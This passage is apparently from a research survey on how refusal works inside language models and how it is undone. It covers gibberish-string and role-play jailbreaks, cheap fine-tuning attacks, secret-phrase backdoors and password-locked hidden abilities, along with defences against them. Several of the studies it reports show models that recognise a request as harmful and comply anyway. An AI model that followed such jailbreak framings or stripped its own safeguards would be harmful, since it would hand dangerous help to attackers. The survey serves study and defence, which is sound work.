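They also examined a near-gibberish string that jailbroke the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model. Adding the string to 128 harmful requests reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level for harmless requests, whereas a random string of the same length left it high. Attention heads, which gather information from other positions in the text, were part of the cause. The heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the harmful request, but with the string added they drew mainly on the string.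 The experiment covered only one string and one small model, but it showed one way added text can stop a refusal while the request is still plainly visible.

More than one direction in a model's activations can control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety, for lack of ability and for lack of information. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, according to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages. The direction Arditi and colleagues found is therefore one effective way to control refusal, but removing it may leave other parts of the mechanism in place.

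Arditi and colleagues warned that the "refusal direction" in a model's activations might represent harm or danger rather than refusal itself. If so, a jailbreak that suppressed it might work by leading the model to represent the request as harmless.

### Recognising harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence of two separate signals, a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the later tokens just before the reply. Pushing a model along the harmfulness direction could make it treat a harmless instruction as harmful, while pushing it along the refusal direction usually made it refuse without reversing its classification of the instruction as harmful or harmless.

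Whether a model represents a request as harmful and whether it refuses can diverge. A model can represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, which may explain some refusals of innocent questions. A jailbreak can also suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

*HARC* (2026) found that the similarity between a model's harm and refusal directions depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions differ most in the late layers, which are closest to the output, and the general pattern also appeared in five model families. As a defence, *HARC* proposes fine-tuning the model to link the two directions, so that recognising harm is more likely to lead to refusal, and reports that this improves safety without reducing general ability.

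But measurements of harmfulness at the end of an instruction can be misleading. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) took such measurements in models from 75 pretraining runs, and in 71 of those runs the instruction's final token explained the results. If harmful and harmless instructions tend to end differently, the measured harm signal may partly reflect the ending. Some of the signal seemed real, because models made by the same recipe still gave similar results even after the final token was controlled for, at least among the recipes checked. Evidence that pushing along the harmfulness direction changes a model's judgement is also stronger than a measurement alone.

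### Models that name the danger and comply

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reading it is a less technical way to check whether they have noticed the harm. In *Knowing-but-Doing*, Qin, Lian and colleagues (2026) used this reasoning to study role-play jailbreaks. They chose 80 fictional characters in four equal groups: heroes such as Superman, good characters with serious flaws, egoists such as Jack Sparrow, and villains such as the Joker. They matched each character with five harmful tasks that suited it, rewrote the tasks as scenes, and tested the resulting 400 cases on eight models. The table covers five of the models.

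| Model | No role-play | Heroes | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | 21.0% | 33.0% | 84.8% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.1% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 78.0% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.9% | 16.0% | 27.0% | 83.7% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 55.7% | 18.5% | 35.4% | 76.1% | 57.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 10.5% | 8.1% | 3.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% |

Playing a hero made all five models safer than they were without role-play. In most of them, the largest drop in safety came between the flawed but good characters and the egoists, so a character willing to break rules for personal gain could make a model less safe without being cruel. GPT-OSS was the main exception. Playing villains had little effect on it, possibly because it often failed to stay in character.

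The researchers checked whether the villains had simply received easier tasks. Without role-play, Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers 60% of the time on both the hero and villain tasks. With role-play, the rate fell to 16% for heroes and rose to 87% for villains. In a second check, the researchers swapped the two sets of tasks. Heroes still gave few harmful answers, 27% on their own tasks and 18% on the villains'. But villains gave harmful answers 59% of the time on both sets, about the same as the 60% without role-play in the first check. The researchers caution against combining figures from different checks, but the evidence that playing a hero makes this model safer is more consistent than the evidence that playing a villain makes it less safe.

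Qin and colleagues then had another language model read the reasoning of the four models whose reasoning was visible. When Qwen3 32B played villains, its reasoning identified the request as harmful or against the rules in 66% of cases, and it gave a harmful answer in 86%. It must therefore have given a harmful answer despite identifying the problem in at least 52% of cases. The corresponding minimum for DeepSeek-V3.2 is about 47%.

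The most common stated reason for complying was that the character required it. Qin and colleagues call this "moral justification", a term from the psychologist Albert Bandura's work on how people excuse their own harmful acts. The comparison with people may be misleading. Bandura used the term for presenting harm as serving a higher purpose, but here it mostly means the model wrote that it had to stay in character, as the prompt had told it to.

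According to the paper, 92% of successful villain jailbreaks contained such a justification after the model had identified the harm. That can't be right for Qwen3 32B, which identified any harm in only 66% of its reasoning. The 92% figure matches the share of Qwen3 32B's villain cases that contained such a justification, whether or not the model had mentioned a risk.

Written reasoning may also differ from the process that produces the answer. A judge that saw only the reasoning predicted, with 93.5% agreement, whether the model would comply. The reasoning therefore usually contained the decision, but the stated reason may not have caused it.

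Qin and colleagues tried to weaken the link between the character and the harmful answer by training Qwen3 8B on 180 examples, mixed with some harmless role-play. In the examples, the character notices the urge to comply, rejects it and refuses in its own voice. On new cases with familiar characters, the harmful-answer rate fell from 25.8% to 8.6%, and the model stayed in character just as well. Another safety-trained model, RealSafe-R1, had a slightly lower rate of 5.0% without being trained specifically to stop using the character to justify harmful answers. The improvement is therefore useful for role-play apps, but it does not confirm that this justification caused the harmful answers.

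### The safety relay

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) directly tested how role-play affects the internal signals of four fairly small open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. They took 920 harmful requests from the standard sets AdvBench and HarmBench and wrote a harmless version of each with the same subject and form.

They put these requests into four role-play frames. The characters, none of them villains, were a threat analyst, a colonel in military intelligence, a member of a "red team" that simulates attacks, and a historian of security breaches. Each frame had a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task, rules and answer format.

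Without role-play, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the request set. With role-play, the average refusal rate across the four frames was between 0% and 10.4%. Qwen3 14B went from refusing 99.4% of AdvBench requests to refusing none.

The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because for three of the models the plain requests came with a short system message containing an instruction to be helpful, and the role-play versions did not. Gemma had no system message in either condition, and its refusals also fell sharply.

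#### What happened to the harm signal

The researchers measured the average difference between a model's activations for harmful requests and for their harmless versions. They measured it over the words of the request and again over the tokens that introduce the assistant's reply, before the model had written anything. If *r* is this difference without role-play and δ is the difference with it, the strength of the remaining signal is:

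strength = ⟨δ, *r*⟩ / ⟨*r*, *r*⟩

A value of 1 means role-play left the signal at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remained in that direction. The table gives averages over the last quarter of the layers for AdvBench requests that the models refused without role-play. The ranges exclude only Qwen3, which kept no refusals, so no comparison was possible.

| Position | Role-play removed the refusal | The model still refused |
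|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 |
| Where the reply begins | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

The signal at the request was about equally strong in both groups. It was much weaker at the start of the reply, and weakest when the model stopped refusing. In Qwen3, it was 0.76 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the reply. The pattern was similar for the HarmBench requests. Chowdhury and colleagues call the proposed link between recognising harm and refusing the "safety relay", and say that role-play weakens it.

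Part of the difference between the two positions arises because these models read from left to right. Instructions placed after a request can affect only later activations, not those at the request itself. However, the persona and some of the scenario came before the request, and the signal at the request was still strong. The comparison between lost and kept refusals is more informative than the difference between positions, because both groups had the same frames. The result held when the researchers used a common reference direction and left out the smallest groups.

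The relay still only describes a pattern. The values measure the distance between two averages, and a model might keep information about harm in a form this distance doesn't capture.

#### Restoring the signal

To test whether the weakened signal caused the loss of refusal, the researchers added the missing part back where the reply begins and left the role-play prompt unchanged. With the best settings, this restored refusal in Llama for every request that it had stopped refusing under role-play, in all four frames. In Gemma and Qwen2.5, the best settings restored refusal for 71% to 100% of such requests.

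They also removed the signal from plain requests. At the best settings, Llama and Qwen2.5 then failed to refuse 89% to 97% of the requests they had previously refused, and Gemma 56% to 76%. These effects are strong for a change to the activations at only a few tokens, made before the model had written its first word.

The results for Qwen3 were much less consistent. Restoring the signal raised refusals by 99.2 percentage points under the red-team frame but by only 0.2 under the military one. Removing it from plain AdvBench requests lowered refusals by no more than 6.4 points. This model seems to have other ways of producing a refusal, or the researchers intervened in the wrong place.

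These figures are also probably optimistic, because the researchers tested the changes on the same requests they used to calculate them, then reported the best of many settings. They call this part of the work exploratory.

#### Which parts of the frame matter

A further experiment included or left out each part of the frame, making eight combinations. These are the averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5:

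| Parts included | Harmful answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Closing instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

Each part of the role-play frame had a small effect alone. The separate increases in the rate of harmful answers add up to about 22 percentage points, but the complete frame raised the rate by 66 points. A developer who tested each part separately would greatly underestimate the danger of the whole frame.

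Without the persona, the scenario and instructions produced harmful answers to almost two-thirds of the requests. Adding the persona raised that figure by another 14 percentage points. This increase is less certain than the others because the language models judging the answers marked many of their decisions as doubtful. If all of those decisions were wrong in the least favourable way, the persona's effect could disappear, but the large effects of the scenario and instructions would remain.

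#### The cost for harmless requests

The researchers next tried to cancel the effect of individual parts of the frame by shifting a model's activations towards their average when that part was absent. They used 258 AdvBench requests, most of which had appeared earlier in the work. When the frame had no persona, cancelling the scenario's effect reduced harmful answers by 13.2 to 71.7 points across the four models.

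But the change also raised refusals of the matching harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The increase was 13.9 points in Qwen2.5 and 0.3 in Qwen3, where it had also done least to prevent harmful answers. A developer couldn't use the change as a defence, because it often makes the model refuse more in general rather than helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

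In a narrower change to Llama, the researchers replaced the output of three attention heads in one layer with the output those heads had given without the scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56.2 points, and refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4. Changing random groups of heads from the same layer did not produce this reduction in harmful answers. However, the low refusal rate is not much of an achievement, because the role-play frame had already left few useful answers to harmless requests. Before the change, only 14.3% were useful, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or off the subject.

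The researchers suspected that these heads distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Moving the heads' output from one kind of prompt to the other had a large effect, but so did moving it between two differently worded prompts that both asked for analysis. The heads affect refusal, but their function is still unknown.

#### How far the results extend

In several smaller tests, Chowdhury and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen3 when the model reasoned before answering, and under role-play prompts written by other language models. Llama 3.1 70B also showed the pattern but resisted much better. The red-team frame raised its rate of harmful answers from 2.5% to 34.2%, but it still refused most requests.

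All the tests were in English and used open-weight models that were well behind the best models of 2026. Humans did not check a representative sample of the final labels. Under one frame, the judges also marked 31.4% of Llama's answers to harmless requests as harmful. The frame may have led the model to produce harmful content that nobody asked for, but the judges may have been wrong, or some of the supposedly harmless requests may have been poorly written.

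### A new character or a weaker signal?

Role-play could weaken refusal by making the model act as someone who wouldn't refuse. It could also weaken the refusal signal directly, without significantly changing the model's character. The experiments support both explanations, but for different kinds of role-play.

The choice of character mattered in the tests by Qin and colleagues, where playing heroes made the models safer. Safety training is unlikely to have included many scenes with either Superman or the Joker, so if an unfamiliar frame alone weakened refusal, both should have led to more harmful answers. The result is therefore hard to explain by mismatched generalisation alone, and fits the view that a model predicts what a particular character would do.

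Refusal can weaken without the model taking on a villainous character, though. Removing the refusal direction made models comply while their ordinary answers stayed much the same. Chowdhury and colleagues used personas of respectable professionals, and also got many harmful answers with no explicit persona. They could also restore refusals while leaving the role-play prompt in place.

A defender of the character explanation could reply that a scenario and instructions imply a character even if they don't name one. Someone writing a technical report on an attack is expected to describe it, so a model may take on the role of a helpful analyst without being told to. What the researchers call the persona may therefore contain only some of the prompt's information about who is speaking. *Who's asking?* found that altering how a model represents its user can also change whether it answers, so the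 character that matters may sometimes be the user's.

Both explanations can be true of the same reply. A prompt might move the model towards a character who would comply, and this might weaken the refusal signal at the start of the reply. Lu and colleagues made persona jailbreaks less effective by capping activations along the Assistant Axis to keep models near the assistant persona, which offers some support for this. But that axis may overlap with the directions that control refusal, so the cap could have strengthened refusal directly. A better test would measure the persona and the refusal signal on the same prompts, then restore each one separately to see whether the other recovers.

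The weaker signal is currently the better-supported immediate cause of lost refusals, at least in small open-weight models. The character seems to affect how much the signal weakens, and a heroic character may even strengthen it. A defence that only stopped models from playing villains would miss the threat analyst and colonel frames, which removed almost every refusal in tests by Chowdhury and colleagues.

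## Undoing refusal with cheap fine-tuning

A role-play jailbreak doesn't change a model's parameters, so its effect ends with the conversation. A fine-tuning attack trains a safety-trained model further to make it comply with harmful requests. This can permanently weaken the model's refusals, so that plain requests work without a role-play story. The attacker can download an open-weight model or use a company's fine-tuning service, which trains a private copy of a closed model on examples the customer uploads. The customer can use the copy but doesn't receive its parameters.

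Further training can also teach a model something new, such as a subject missing from its corpus, but the data then has to contain the new material. A fine-tuning attack only has to change how the model responds to requests it could already answer. Refusals can also weaken by accident, for example when a developer trains a model on harmless data to make it better at medical questions. The training program works the same way in each case, so to tell them apart, one has to look at the data and at what the model could do beforehand.

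### Ten examples for under 20 cents

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's paid service, and Meta's Llama 2-7B-Chat on their own computers. They then tested both models on 330 harmful requests that were not in the training data, covering 11 categories. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table shows the share that scored 5. The rates before fine-tuning differ because each kind of training data came with its own system prompt.

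| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples of an obedient character | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (harmless) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. The same attack on Llama 2 took only five parameter updates.

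The obedient-character examples contained nothing harmful. They taught the model to identify as an agent that always obeys and to carry out harmless requests in that role. Before the training, describing this character in the prompt was not enough to jailbreak either model, perhaps because their developers had trained them to resist role-play jailbreaks. After training on a few of these examples, the models usually complied with harmful requests addressed to the character.

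Alpaca and Dolly are general-purpose collections of instructions and answers, which many developers used with no bad intentions. Fine-tuning on them weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals less than the attacks did, but still made the model several times more likely to give a harmful answer. Refusals of requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others.

Early attacks on open-weight models were also cheap. One team cut refusals of unsafe requests from 100% to about 1% by training a small set of added parameters, according to a summary in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025).

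### Later measurements

Newer small models have not proved much more resistant. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on ten harmful examples, using a standard method with no protection for refusals. Attacks then succeeded 67.5% to 75.0% of the time on three standard sets of harmful requests. Both models date from 2024 and are far smaller than the best open-weight models of 2026. But in *Fool's Gold*, Microsoft researcher Russinovich (2026) writes that versions with their refusals removed appear within days of almost every popular open-weight release. Newer attacks need even less data than the ten examples used in *RefusalGuard*.

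Fraser and colleagues studied accidental damage more closely. They trained two small open-weight models on the Alpaca and Dolly datasets, after removing anything related to safety, and repeated each run five times with different random seeds (the numbers that determine the random parts of training). The rate of harmful answers rose substantially in every case. But two Llama models trained identically except for the seed answered 73% and 82% of the harmful requests. Researchers who train each model only once could easily mistake a gap of that size for the effect of a defence.

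They also trained the Llama model on its own answers to the training questions, which did far less damage than training it on the human-written answers. The harm therefore seems to come from new content or an unfamiliar style in the data, rather than from training itself. However, it is unclear which models they started from, because the paper describes both as instruction-tuned but links to the base versions. If they used the base versions, some of the increase may come from the models learning to answer questions at all.

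Results are more mixed for models that developers have fine-tuned and shared publicly. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) found that eight public models related to Llama 3.2 1B Instruct scored an average of 4.9 points lower for safety than that model. One of the eight was the base model Meta had started from, and without it the average loss is 3.1 points. Individual models ranged from 14.2 points less safe to 6.2 points safer, and the makers of some had weakened refusals on purpose. Four models related to Qwen3 1.7B showed no average loss. So harmless fine-tuning often weakens refusal, but developers have to test the resulting model to know by how much. Training on some narrow datasets, such as insecure code, can also make a model behave badly in ways well beyond weaker refusal.

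### Three routes to the same compliance

Two models that comply equally often may differ internally. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) removed the refusals of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B in three ways. The first was supervised training on harmful requests paired with harmful answers. The second was reinforcement learning, in which a judge model rewarded the model's own answers for being harmful. The third was removing the refusal direction, which needs no training. All three brought the models close to the maximum harmfulness score on plain requests.

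| Measure | Original | Supervised training | Reinforcement learning | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, Qwen | 83.8% | 74.6% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| School mathematics, Llama | 76.9% | 2.4% | 77.5% | 77.0% |
| Valid harmful answers, Qwen | 19.8% | 54.0% | 56.2% | 53.8% |
| Valid harmful answers, Llama | 21.8% | 30.9% | 66.4% | 60.0% |

The last two rows count only answers that complied and passed a check on their content. Supervised training severely lowered Llama's score on the mathematics test, while the other methods barely lowered it. Kabir and Tiganj ran each kind of training once and did not fully match the settings, so their choice of settings may explain some of the damage. Nikolić and colleagues had found that fine-tuning preserved most of a model's accuracy.

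After reinforcement learning, both models still judged harmful requests to be against the rules when asked, about as reliably as before, but complied with them anyway. After supervised training, they mostly lost this judgement. Kabir and Tiganj also told each model to think about safety before answering. On their five-point scale, this lowered the reinforcement-trained Qwen's score from 5.0 to 1.0, but the supervised one's only from 4.8 to 4.1. They conclude that supervised training makes a model unresponsive to such reminders, but their Llama results don't support this, because the scores fell by similar amounts, from 5.0 to 2.7 after reinforcement learning and from 4.9 to 2.5 after supervised training.

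As a side effect, reinforcement learning led the models to claim they had done things they could not do and to make up facts about things that do not exist. Llama accepted 97.0% of questions about nonexistent things, up from 16.0% before the training. Someone using such a model for a dangerous purpose would get answers but have little reason to trust them.

### Restoring an ability or teaching one

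The main argument that a fine-tuning attack restores abilities rather than teaching them is that ten examples can't contain the answers to 330 requests in 11 categories. Later experiments have strengthened this argument. Kabir and Tiganj used reinforcement learning on eight requests from a single category, such as deception or violence, then tested the models on 16 categories. The average harmfulness score was about 4.6 out of 5, and only slightly higher for the category in the training data. A model trained on privacy requests was the main exception. The training supplied requests and scores, but no answers to copy. The obedient-character examples in the 2023 study contained no harmful information either.

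Many tests measure only whether a model complies, so the new answers may be invented. In a test that also checked content, reinforcement learning on 64 requests roughly tripled the share of test requests to which Llama gave valid harmful answers, to 66.4%. The 64 requests had no answers attached, so they are very unlikely to be the source of that much correct material.

It is harder to rule out that safety training damaged the knowledge and a few examples repaired it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that it isn't always clear whether fine-tuning reveals a hidden ability or restores a lost one. Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary safety-trained model can still do, so the researchers made models whose hidden abilities they knew in advance.

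### Password-locked models

Researchers trained a capable model on prompts with and without a password. Prompts with the password were paired with good answers and the rest with answers from a much weaker model, so the finished model did well with the password and badly without it. The researchers took its score with the password as a measure of its ability, then tried to recover that score by fine-tuning the model without using the password.

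They tested this on programming, mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and multiple-choice questions. On the tasks with long answers, one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer is a single letter. A choice among four options carries at most two bits of information, so each example provides little evidence about whether the model should be trying its best.

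Training on one branch of mathematics also restored the model's ability in the others, and could do so even when each branch had a different password. Similarly, in a fine-tuning attack, training on examples from one harmful subject leads the model to answer questions on many.

The quality of the examples mattered more than the number. Fine-tuning the locked model on a mediocre model's answers made it better than the mediocre model, but it stayed below its own hidden ability no matter how many examples the researchers added. Reinforcement learning that only marked answers right or wrong recovered most of the locked model's programming ability. It worked less well in mathematics because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

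Abilities hidden by fine-tuning might be unusually easy to recover. To check, Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models from scratch to hide an ability. Recovering it took two to four times as much data as in models fine-tuned to hide it, but that was still not much data.

A password is a simpler condition than the ones that decide whether a chatbot refuses. The researchers had also trained most of the hidden skills to a high level just before hiding them, which may have made them easier to bring back than skills a model picked up from a few web pages. On the other hand, a locked model has learned to give worse answers, while a safety-trained model has only learned to decline, which seems easier to reverse. The experiments make restoration by far the better explanation of fine-tuning attacks, though they can't show that any particular answer came from hidden knowledge.

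### Refusals in the first few words

If the ability is still there, it remains to explain why a handful of examples can bring it back when a company may have used many thousands to suppress it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the start of a reply. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

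P(harmful answer) = P(first token) × P(the rest, given the first token)

Safety training can make a whole harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the probability of its first token. Suppose the first token has a probability of 0.5, and the rest of the answer has a probability of 0.5 once that token is written, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.25. Cutting the first probability to 0.0001 cuts the total to 0.00005. But the second probability is still 0.5, so if the model does write the first token, it is as likely as before to complete the answer.

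Several measurements support this. Llama 2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96.1% of harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers started a base model's reply with a short refusal, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. Nobody had trained these base models to refuse, but text that opens with an apology rarely continues with instructions. Conversely, the safety-trained Llama 2 completed 42.1% of harmful answers when the researchers supplied the first five tokens, and 57.0% when they supplied forty.

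This also helps explain why fine-tuning attacks work so quickly. Ordinary fine-tuning reduces the sum of −log P(token) over each example answer. In a harmful answer, a first token with a probability of 0.001 adds 6.9 to the sum, while a later token with a probability of 0.5 adds 0.7. Training therefore has the largest effect on the opening, which is where most of the refusal is. When the researchers trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

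Shallow refusals are a good explanation of why supplying the first words of an answer works, but they explain only part of why fine-tuning does. To make refusals deeper, the researchers trained Llama 2 on examples in which a harmful answer begins, breaks off and turns into a refusal. Attacks that supplied the first five tokens then worked 2.8% of the time instead of 42.1%. The model also lost less safety when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still make it unsafe, although in several cases the attack worked less often.

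Later work has found other ways to make refusals deeper. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents safety examples in a planned order, which suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens of a harmful answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard training. Other evidence suggests that only the refusal behaviour is shallow. According to *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the signal of harm in a model's internal state becomes clearer as a harmful answer goes on. The signal is easiest to read when researchers insert the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's reply, and is much weaker at the ordinary words of the answer. This fits Zhao and colleagues' evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

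### The pull of pretraining

Another explanation is based on the amount of training data. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models are "elastic", meaning that a little further training can bring their behaviour close to what it was before safety training. They treat a language model as a program for compressing text, because a model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits. A model with limited capacity fits its largest dataset best, since that saves the most space overall.

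Suppose someone adds a small third dataset to the pretraining and safety data. The main theorem implies that the fit to each of the first two gets worse in inverse proportion to its size:

size of pretraining data × loss of fit to it ≈ size of safety data × loss of fit to it

If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, the same disturbance should do roughly 10,000 times as much damage to the safety training as to the pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where one pull stretches the weaker spring further. They also report that a model's performance drops quickly under reverse training, then levels off as it nears its pretraining behaviour. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

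The proof assumes the model compresses all three datasets together, but real models learn from them in sequence, and the most recent training may have more effect than its size suggests. The argument also applies to everything a model learns from a small dataset, including how to follow instructions. In Kabir and Tiganj's experiments, reinforcement learning removed nearly all of the refusals but barely changed scores on an instruction-following test (from 68.9% to 66.8% for Qwen and from 60.3% to 60.9% for Llama). A general return to pretrained behavior should have reduced instruction following too. The content of the new data must therefore matter as well as the amount, since rewarding compliance discourages refusal without discouraging instruction following.

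### A small change on top of old abilities

A third line of research examines what fine-tuning changes inside a model. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023) found that fine-tuning rarely altered the model's underlying abilities. It usually added a minimal change on top, which they call a wrapper, that only made those abilities seem to have changed. Further training on a task that needed an old ability brought it back within a few updates. They warned that a developer could accidentally remove a safety wrapper by training a model on an unrelated task.

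In a second study, Jain, Lubana and colleagues studied safety training in particular (*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, 2024). They built an artificial language in which every instruction combines an operation with the thing it acts on, so they could control exactly which instructions counted as unsafe. They then compared supervised training, direct preference optimization and unlearning.

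Part of a model's layer multiplies its input *x* by a table of numbers *W*, and safety training changes the result from *Wx* to:

*Wx* + Δ*W x*

The first term is still the old computation. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* found that the second term acted mainly on unsafe inputs and mostly pointed in directions that *W* could not produce (the left null space of *W*). Safety training had therefore added a separate signal for unsafe requests and done little to change the computation that would answer them. Jailbreaks worked by producing inputs on which the second term had less effect.

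The artificial language makes the mechanism easy to see, but real requests don't divide so neatly into safe and unsafe. The researchers confirmed only some of their findings on Llama models. Still, the result agrees with the work on the refusal direction, where removing one signal barely reduced a model's measured ability.

A fine-tuning attack can do more than remove a model's refusals. Kabir and Tiganj put the original refusal direction back into each of their jailbroken models. This largely repaired the models that had lost only that direction and partly repaired the reinforcement-trained ones. It did almost nothing for the models trained on harmful answers, because their changes had spread too widely for one direction to fix.

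### Protecting a company's fine-tuning service

A company that runs the fine-tuning can inspect the data, control the training and test the resulting model. The only detailed public test of screening in the work cited here is from 2023, when Qi, Zeng and colleagues ran existing filters on their 100 harmful examples. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, and the screening on its fine-tuning service stopped none of the examples. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100, so better screening was already possible. But none of the tools, including GPT-4, flagged the obedient-character examples.

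The researchers told OpenAI about the attacks before publishing, so these figures may not reflect its service in 2026. According to Fraser and colleagues, by 2025 OpenAI was screening training data for GPT-4o for explicitly harmful examples. Attackers can still use data that looks harmless, and better screening can't fully prevent this because the harm lies in the data's effect on the model.

The company can also add safety examples. In the 2023 tests, mixing 100 of these with the 100 harmful examples reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. Testing the finished model is useful too, but an attacker can train it to misbehave mainly when a request contains a secret phrase. One such model gave harmful answers to 4.2% of plain requests and 63.3% of those with the phrase.

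Changing the training itself has worked better in experiments. Qi, Panda and colleagues protected the first five tokens of each reply by multiplying the usual update for each token by a weight:

weight = 2 / (1 + (*p*_new / *p*_old)^β)

Here *p*_old is the probability the original model gave the token, *p*_new is its probability now, and β sets how strong the protection is. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the token's probability rises. If training has made a token ten times more likely, a β of 2 cuts the next update to about 2% of its usual size, while a β of 0.1 leaves 89%. The researchers used a β of 2 for the second to fifth tokens, 0.1 for the tokens after that, and a value in between for the first.

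Training on 100 harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers to 4.6% with this protection and 88.9% without it. The model could still learn useful tasks mostly as well as before. It scored 98.5% on a database task, compared with 99.1% under ordinary training. The loss was larger on school mathematics, where it scored 37.4% compared with 41.7%.

Asif and Amiri instead protect the model's internal activity, by penalising any change along a small group of refusal directions. In their tests with ten harmful examples, attack success stayed at or below 3.0%. Accuracy in school mathematics suffered more than they suggest, and was about 10 points lower for Gemma and 9 for Llama than under unprotected training. Their safety results are also hard to interpret, because a second column, which seems to give the share of answers with the maximum harm score, runs from 21% to 35% for the protected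 models. If the column does show that share, it is inconsistent with a success rate of 3%.

### Repairing refusals afterwards

Many developers start from a fine-tuned model that someone else has published, so they could not add safeguards during the fine-tuning. Two studies from 2026 describe ways to repair such models without further training. In one, *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) take the refusal direction from the original model and add it to the fine-tuned model's parameters in a way designed to act mainly on harmful inputs.

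The repair worked much better on some models than on others. On a version of Gemma 2 9B trained for finance, harmful answers to finance requests fell from 71.8% to 7.0%, and the success rate of attacks using strings found by automated search fell from 66% to 1%. On versions of Llama 2 trained for law and finance, these string attacks still worked 43% and 47% of the time, respectively, after the repair. Refusals of harmless requests rose by no more than 1.3 percentage points on any model.

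Han and Takahashi made a patch that users can attach to any model derived from the same original. On the models related to Llama 3.2 1B, it raised the average safety score by about 8.5 points, which was more than the models had lost. On the Qwen models, the extra safety was more likely to come with needless refusals or lower ability.

These repairs could help a developer whose training has weakened refusals by accident. They don't stop someone who wants an unsafe model, because that person can leave them out. Han and Takahashi do not claim that their repair withstands an attacker who adapts to it.

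### Weights that resist retraining

Tamper-resistance methods try to train an open-weight model so that its safety survives whatever a later owner does to it. Their record so far is poor. In a review of this work, Russinovich reports that other researchers have broken two of the best-known methods, TAR and SEAM, without damaging the models' abilities. One critique found that fine-tuning adapted to the defence can defeat this whole class of methods. A broader comparison also found that defences get weaker when the attack changes, so testing a method against older attacks may reveal little about how it will perform after release. A different approach is to leave dangerous documents out of pretraining, so that an attacker would have to teach the model the missing knowledge.

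Russinovich's own method is based on the assumption that attackers will remove the refusals. It trains the model to answer dangerous requests fluently but with a serious mistake once someone removes the refusal direction. Before the attack, the model behaves much as it did without the defence. The method met its targets on seven of eight models. After the attack, between 51% and 90% of those seven models' answers to new dangerous requests contained a flaw that a judge considered fatal to the procedure. That was 27 to 84 percentage points more than in unprotected models after the same attack.

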